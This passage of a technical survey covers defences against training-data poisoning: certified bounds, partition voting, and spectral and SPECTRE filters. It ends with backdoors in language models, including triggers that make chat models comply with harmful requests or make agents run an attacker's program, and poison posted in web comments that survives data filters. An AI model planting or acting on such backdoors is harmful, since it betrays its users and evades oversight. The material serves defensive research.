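|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.8 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.8 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.1 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 11.3 |

Sever always helped, but only a little at 10%. The program removed a fixed amount of data, as in Sever's own experiments, so these results do not contradict the theorem.

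*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* found that Sever greatly weakened an earlier attack, and suggested that an attack might need to explicitly limit the top singular value of the gradients to defeat Sever. HIDRA respects a limit of this kind, but it targets the averaging of vectors in federated learning. The gradient-cancelling attack has no such limit, so it does not test Sever against an attacker that adapts fully to the filter.

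### Bounding the worst loss past a given filter

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) gives an upper bound on the learner's loss under any attack, instead of searching for ever stronger attacks. The learner removes every example outside a permitted region, then minimises a convex loss, such as the hinge loss, on the rest. The adversary may add examples but not change or remove clean ones.

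The bound follows from a short argument. Take any fixed classifier w. Let L be its average loss on the n clean examples, and let M be its largest loss at any point in the permitted region. If the adversary adds an examples, where a is a fraction such as 0.03, the total loss of w is at most

nL + anM.

Training finds the classifier with the lowest total loss, so that classifier's total is no larger. Because losses are never negative, its loss on the clean examples alone is at most that total. Its average clean loss is therefore at most L + aM.

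If a is 0.03, L is 0.03 and M is 2, the bound is 0.03 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.09. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the trained classifier gets at most 9% of the clean examples wrong, whatever the adversary adds.

Every choice of w gives a valid bound, and the algorithm searches for the lowest one. It repeatedly finds the permitted point with the largest loss under the current w and adjusts w to reduce the loss at that point. The points it finds also form an attack. If the damage from this attack is close to the bound, no attack can do much more damage and no valid bound can be much lower.

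The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The permitted region is fixed, so added examples cannot change it.
- The filter removes no clean examples that matter much to the classifier, since the calculation assumes training on all of them.
- The loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data. This requires a large enough dataset and some limit on the weights.

Steinhardt and colleagues first applied the method to an ideal filter that combines the first two detectors listed above and uses the true class means. Even with added data equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for ones and sevens and 10% for dogs and fish. No attack they tried raised the error above 4%. On the film reviews, their attack raised the error from 12% to 23% with 3% added data, even with the ideal filter.

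A real filter has to estimate the class means from corrupted data, which violates the first assumption. Steinhardt and colleagues adapted their method to this case, although the upper bound and the attack no longer have to match. With 5% added data, ones and sevens remained safe. With 30%, the attack moved the estimated means enough to rotate the line between them, so the filter would accept examples far outside the original region. The error rose to 40% for ones and sevens, and to 22% for dogs and fish.

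The calculation also needs the clean data, which a user under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, rather than for guaranteeing the performance of a deployed system. The upper bound does not apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) studies models that keep learning from a stream of examples, where an attacker can adapt each bad example to the model's current state. It analyzes the loss after the distribution of the model's parameters has stabilized.

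### A vote among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a certificate that needs neither clean data nor a convex loss. Their method limits how many models each example can influence, instead of trying to find bad examples.

1. Assign every training example to one of k parts, using a hash, which is a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by k.
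2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, let the k models vote, and return the most popular label.

An example's hash must not depend on the other examples. If the learner assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, one inserted example could move all the later ones to different parts and affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the learner sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed.

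Suppose there are 50 parts, and the vote on some input is 35 to 15. An added example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nine additions can at worst make the vote 26 to 24, which leaves the label the same, but a tenth could produce a tie. The same limit applies to deletions.

Replacing an example means deleting it from one part and adding a new one, possibly to another part, so it can change two votes. Four replacements can bring the vote to 27 to 23, and a fifth could produce a tie. The input is therefore safe against nine additions or four replacements, or against ten or five if the tie-breaking rule favours the current winner. An input with a vote of 26 to 24 may have no protection, since one added example can produce a tie.

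The argument also holds starting from the corrupted training set, so the user can count the votes there. If the vote is 35 to 15 and the attacker added at most nine examples, the clean data would have produced the same label. The certificate shows only that the attack did not change the label, not that the label is correct.

### How many changes the vote can withstand

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for three standard image datasets. The last column is the number of additions or deletions at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified. The number of safe replacements is about half as large.

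| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified additions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

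For the digits, 509 changes are 0.85% of the training set, while nine changes are 0.018% for CIFAR-10. More parts allow larger certificates in principle, but each model then has fewer examples to learn from. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 weakens the models so much that the certificates shrink.

The size of each part limits the share of bad examples the method can tolerate. Even a unanimous vote among k models withstands at most k/2 additions. If each part holds s examples, the training set holds ks, so the tolerable share is at most 1/(2s). Certifying against additions equal to 1% of the data therefore requires models that can learn from at most 50 examples each. With parts of the same size, a larger dataset raises the number of bad examples the vote can withstand, but not their share.

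*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this kind of limit is unavoidable. It conjectures that if the most data-efficient learner needs s examples for a task, no defence can tolerate more than about n/s bad examples among n. If this is true, partition voting with that learner is optimal up to a constant factor, and better certificates would have to come mainly from learners that need less data.

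Clean unlabelled inputs can reduce the amount of labelled data needed. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn general features from all the inputs and use only the labels in its own part, so a flipped label affects one vote. Using this method with 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 flipped labels, with 89.0% accuracy. For traffic signs, they certified half the test images against 176 flips, with 95.8% accuracy.

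### Later certificates

Several methods vary how the models share data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes bagging, in which each model learns from an independent random sample and the certificates hold with high probability rather than with certainty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and trains each model on a combination of several, which gives stronger certificates than training each model on a separate part.

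These methods assume that a single bad example can change a model's vote, but an attacker may need to change many examples in that model's part of the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) therefore uses information about the models to calculate the worst effect that flipped labels can have on the ensemble's vote.

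*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition voting to language models, which produce many words instead of one label. In one test, an attacker manipulated 10% of the preference data (records of which of two answers people preferred) to make a small model bring up a chosen subject. The attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the subject, against a single model at a low randomness setting, but less than 2% of the time against 20 models that voted on each word or word fragment.

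A vote among 20 models can be certified against at most ten added examples, so the basic kind of certificate can't cover an attack on 10% of a large dataset. The measured protection was much better than the proven guarantee, at least against this attack.

Partitioning works less well when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other, where an attacker may change both labels and links. When both can be attacked, the data can be split into only about ten parts. Training the models partly on predicted labels and links raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, but hardly any predictions could be certified against even one bad label or link.

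### Accuracy against assumptions

The partition certificate requires no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, so it would hold for Gaussian data, word counts and a dataset with rare groups that a filter might remove. It also applies to individual predictions, whereas the theorems for filters bound only the average error.

The voting method lowers accuracy even when nobody attacks. It reached 70.2% on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary network in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* reached 95.0%. Part of this gap comes from different network designs, but each voting model also trained on only about 1,000 images.

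*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* also tested its attack against partition voting on handwritten digits, with added examples equal to 0.8% of the clean data. With 1,200 parts, the vote reduced the damage to logistic regression from 8.3 points to 4.7. But for a convolutional network, the defence lowered accuracy more than the attack did. The attack reduced the accuracy of a single undefended network from 99.1% to 96.4%, while the vote reached only 95.5% on clean data.

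In that test, a user who mainly cares about average accuracy would have done better without the defence. The vote is more useful when a few particular predictions matter a lot and the attacker can insert only a handful of examples.

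## Filtering the training data of deep networks and language models

Most of the attacks described so far try to make a model wrong as often as possible, but a backdoor attack targets only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small mark on a photograph. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger and labels them with a chosen class. The trained model then assigns that class to almost any input with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean test data hardly changes, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor.

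### Why a bound on average error does not rule out a backdoor

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 photographs. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that adding 250 images, about 0.5% of that number, was often enough to install a backdoor. If the guarantee of 2η + ε under nasty noise applied here, it would limit the error on clean inputs to about 1% + ε.

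Suppose one clean photograph in a million contains the trigger. A classifier that is wrong on all of these and right on everything else has an error of 0.0001%, a ten-thousandth of what the guarantee allows. In general, if triggered inputs have probability p and the average error is at most e, the error on triggered inputs is at most e/p. This bound is vacuous when p ≤ e.

Lowering the noise rate does not help in practice. To bring 2η below one in a million, a dataset of 50,000 images would have to contain no bad images at all, since the limit works out to 0.025 images.

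A network that fits its training data well will learn the backdoor through ordinary training. Among 50,000 clean photographs, the expected number with the trigger is 0.05, so the 250 planted images are almost certainly the only evidence about how to label such inputs.

The partition certificates in the previous section do cover individual triggered inputs, but on CIFAR-10 they typically withstand only a handful of added images.

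### Looking for the trigger inside the network

Tran and colleagues adapted the spectral filter for mean estimation to this problem by applying it to representations, the lists of numbers that a later layer of the network computes from each image.

1. Train a network on the whole dataset.
2. For each class, compute the representations of its training images and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most, and score each image by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
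4. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the attacker may have added.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The supporting lemma concerns a class in which a fraction η of the images are poisoned. Suppose the mean representations of the clean and poisoned images are a distance Δ apart, and each group has variance at most σ² in every direction. The gap between the means adds η(1 − η)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins them. If Δ² is at least 6σ²/η, the direction of greatest variance must lie fairly close to that line. A threshold along this direction then separates the groups, with less than a fraction η of each on the wrong side. At η = 5%, the condition requires the means to be at least about 11σ apart.

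Removing poisoned images is harder than estimating a mean. Poisoned images with a smaller gap shift the class mean by less than σ√(6η). The filter for means allows errors of this order, but these images may still be enough to install a backdoor.

The lemma assumes a large gap and does not show that training produces one. Tran and colleagues argue that training tends to do so, because the trigger strongly predicts the label and the network amplifies such signals. In their tests, the filter failed on raw pixels but worked on many of the later layers. But the attacker's images help train those layers, so the attacker has some control over the measurements the filter uses.

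The finite-sample version of the lemma also requires at least on the order of d log n poisoned images, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of images in the class. With constants set to 1, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 would allow only about 29 coordinates, while network layers often have thousands.

The filter nevertheless did well in the original experiments. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 images with a coloured pixel or a small X or L shape to the training set. Before filtering, the networks assigned the attacker's class to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered test images in the main tests. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In one case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

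The method keeps the variance test from the theory but drops the repeated rounds and the stopping rule. It removes a fixed number of images once, so the user needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned ones. Tran and colleagues also tried robust optimisation methods, among which they count Sever, and found that these did not reliably detect the poisoned images.

### Rescaling the clean data first

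Clean images of deer may vary a lot in pose or background. If this variation is larger than the variation the poisoned images add, the top direction has little to do with the trigger. The spectral filter for means had a similar problem with real word vectors, whose variance differs between directions.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by whitening the representations, or rescaling them so that the clean ones vary equally in every direction. A poisoned group hidden in a direction of low variance then stands out. Whitening requires the covariance matrix of the clean representations, which the defender does not have, so SPECTRE estimates it from the poisoned data with a robust filter. It then ranks the images by quantum entropy scoring, which uses several high-variance directions together, and removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as were poisoned.

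The theorem for the robust covariance estimator assumes Gaussian data and needs about d²/η² examples. For the 4,096 coordinates in these experiments and η = 5%, that is about 6.7 billion images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, but each class has only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep only the k directions in which the data vary most. Even for k = 20, the formula gives 160,000 images, so SPECTRE uses the robust estimator with far too little data for the theorem to apply.

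No fixed k worked in every test. A k that is too small may leave out the direction that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, while one that is too large includes directions in which the clean data are far from Gaussian. SPECTRE tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

The table shows how often triggered test images received the attacker's class in CIFAR-10 experiments.

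| Trigger in the training images | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| One of three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Faint periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, the older filter made the attack more successful because it removed clean images and kept the poisoned ones. An attacker can also defeat the filter by using several triggers, since each trigger adds variance in a different direction.

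Robust estimation accounts for a good part of SPECTRE's advantage. With a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed 249 of the poisoned images. Whitening with the ordinary covariance matrix instead removed 203, and using the same scores without whitening removed 131.

SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine tests where the labels would look correct to a human. In five of these tests, spectral signatures found at most one poisoned image.

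### When poisoned images do not stand out

Both filters did much worse in later tests by other researchers. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) planted 100 poisoned images in a class and identified that class for the spectral-signature filter. For most pairs of classes, the filter selected no poisoned images. In *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021), the filter caught 6% of the poisoned images with one network and 45% with another. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports that the spectral-signature filter removed less than half of the poisoned images on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and less than 30% on traffic signs.

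*ASSET* (2023), which also proposes a rival detector, tested SPECTRE against seven attacks. After filtering, the backdoors still worked 50.9% of the time on average. Three attacks succeeded almost every time, and the other four at most about 35% of the time. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) applied SPECTRE to small synthetic datasets that stand in for larger ones. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images well on photographs of house numbers, but its accuracy was never above 50% on another set of photographs.

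These filters rely on poisoned and clean images forming separate groups in the network's representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that this happens with many earlier attacks, then design attacks that avoid it. The new attacks leave the correct labels on some triggered training images, so the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image. They also vary the trigger between training images and use a stronger version at test time. As a result, the poisoned representations no longer form a distinct group, and the attacks get past existing filters of this kind.

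A filter can also fail for unknown reasons. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines spectral scores with a clustering method. On medical images, the combination beat spectral scores alone at every poisoning rate tested. On a non-medical benchmark, both components failed at the highest poisoning rate, even though the attack almost always succeeded. The lemma above suggests that the spectral filter should work better at higher rates, because a larger η reduces the gap it needs. The paper gives a possible explanation for why clustering failed, but none for why the spectral scores did.

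*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the data, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. If every training photograph with a certain logo shows a horse, the logo may be an attacker's trigger or the signature of someone who photographs horses. The paper therefore assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and gives a detection algorithm with a guarantee under a formal version of this assumption. An attacker may be able to violate the assumption by weakening the trigger during training.

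*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* studies training on data from many clients, some of them malicious. Its method trains a second model from scratch in each round, using only the clients that a filter classifies as honest, and stops the training early. With SPECTRE as the filter, this provably prevents the model from learning a backdoor, but the proof covers only a simplified setting. Sever's theorem can also apply to deep networks, but it guarantees only a certain kind of critical point, and a network with a backdoor may be at such a point.

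### Removing examples with a high loss

In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018), Shen and Sanghavi train a model, keep a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest loss, retrain on them, and repeat. The filter relies on a network fitting clean examples sooner than bad ones, and it does not need representations or eigenvectors.

Their theorem covers generalised linear models, in which the response depends on a weighted sum of known features. For a neural network, this corresponds to training the last layer while the others stay fixed. If enough of the examples are clean, each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, apart from a noise term that does not vanish with more data. The theorem allows arbitrary errors in the responses but requires correct inputs, so it does not cover backdoors, whose triggers change the inputs.

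The method still worked on backdoors in four CIFAR-10 tests, reducing the attack's success rate from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%. Poisoned images made up 5% of one class, and Shen and Sanghavi kept 98% of the training set in each round. They stopped training early in the first four rounds, before the network could fit the poisoned images. Without early stopping, the method performed poorly.

Later experiments found the reverse pattern. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), the average loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than on clean ones in the first few epochs for all nine attacks tested, and it fell faster for stronger attacks. A trigger is easy to learn because it is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, while clean images vary in many ways and some are hard to classify. Trimming the examples with the highest losses would therefore remove clean images and keep the poisoned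 ones. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* instead treats the examples with the lowest early losses as suspicious and trains the network to unlearn them.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, also found that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, but it found exceptions for one of the oldest attacks. A user who does not know the attack therefore cannot tell whether to remove the examples with the lowest or the highest loss.

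### Language models and a near-constant number of documents

Companies train language models mostly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

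Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to poison a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The amount of data grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller models were also trained on half or double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They ran each setting three times, which gave 72 models.

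Each poisoned document was designed to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. An increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The effect of the 250 documents was about the same for the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, as for the largest, where they made up 0.00016%.

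Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with examples that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

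### What a constant number means for theorems about fractions

If the number of bad documents stays at 250 while the dataset grows, the noise rate η tends to zero, and so does a bound such as 2η. Theorems for filters then guarantee nearly perfect average accuracy, and the experiments are consistent with this because the trigger almost never occurs in clean text. But the backdoor remains just as effective, so a small η does not imply that a model is safe from targeted attacks.

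If the number of bad documents is fixed, detecting them becomes harder as the dataset grows. The lemma of Tran and colleagues requires a gap of at least σ√(6/η) between clean and poisoned representations, and this threshold grows with the square root of the dataset's size. If we treat the shares of tokens above as shares of documents, the required gap is about 410σ for the smallest model and 1,900σ for the largest. The lemma gives only a sufficient condition, so a filter might succeed with a smaller gap. But in the largest dataset, even a gap of 100σ would add only 1.6% of σ² to the variance, which natural variation could easily hide.

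The finite-sample condition is also restrictive. With about 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and constants set to 1, it would hold only for representations with at most 13 coordinates.

Partition certificates guarantee robustness to a given number of bad examples, so in principle they are better suited to an attack that adds 250 documents. But even if the models' vote were unanimous, the defense would need about 500 separate language models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data.

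### Filtering text from the web

Developers filter web text for quality before training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much poisoned text would survive this filtering if an attacker posted it in public comment sections. They inserted the text into stored copies of web pages, to avoid harming real websites, and ran the copies through the open-source filters used to build the Dolma 3 dataset.

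| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

An attempt on a random page has an overall chance of about 0.13% of ending up in the training data. An attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

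The filters remove most pages but do not detect poison. Of the pages whose comments survived conversion, 5.5% passed all the filters when the comments were poisoned and 7.2% when they were natural, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Each filter evaluates a whole page, so a short comment is more likely to pass if the rest of the page is good.

A filter would have to catch nearly all poisoned documents. If an attacker gets 25,000 into the raw data and only 100 can safely remain, the filter must remove 99.6% of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also point out the need for near-perfect recall in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and their experiments suggest that the poisoned documents would show few signs that a filter could detect.

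Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. Only the initial training data was poisoned. This created a backdoor that made the agent issue a command that would download and run the attacker's program.

With 0.1% poisoned text, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on the target's computer. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. On a standard set of clean prompts, the poisoned agents never issued the command, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned models.

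Poisoned documents that stated the association in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation chat transcripts, which achieved only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. A filter can look for chat formatting or a rare string, but a prose document that mentions an ordinary file path contains neither.

The results also qualify the finding that an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned documents, since the number evidently depends on the behaviour the attacker wants to plant. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the rare-string backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

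Clean training after poisoning had different effects in the two 2026 studies. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over a competitor, with no trigger. In their largest model, 0.1% poisoned text raised the rate at which the model favoured that company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Larger models lost more of the effect in this study but kept a stronger backdoor in the tests by Hu and colleagues. One possible reason is that ordinary conversations can correct a general preference but rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the model's response to it.

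Filters that compare the meaning of examples have a similar weakness. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) used a common word as the trigger and a related output as the target, in a dataset of clothing images paired with text. The researchers measured distances between examples with CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors. The distances for clean and poisoned examples largely overlapped, so no threshold could separate them well.

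A defender can search fine-tuning data for words that occur suspiciously often with one label. But *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this works only for classification, since ordinary instructions and answers have no labels. It proposes training the model to neutralise backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

Some proposals for filtering web text rely on where the text came from. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. They also tested rewriting the training text with a language model. This removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

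Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by restricting its permissions or asking a person to approve risky commands. Such a check does not require recognising the trigger, because the backdoor can do harm only if the agent carries out the attacker's command.
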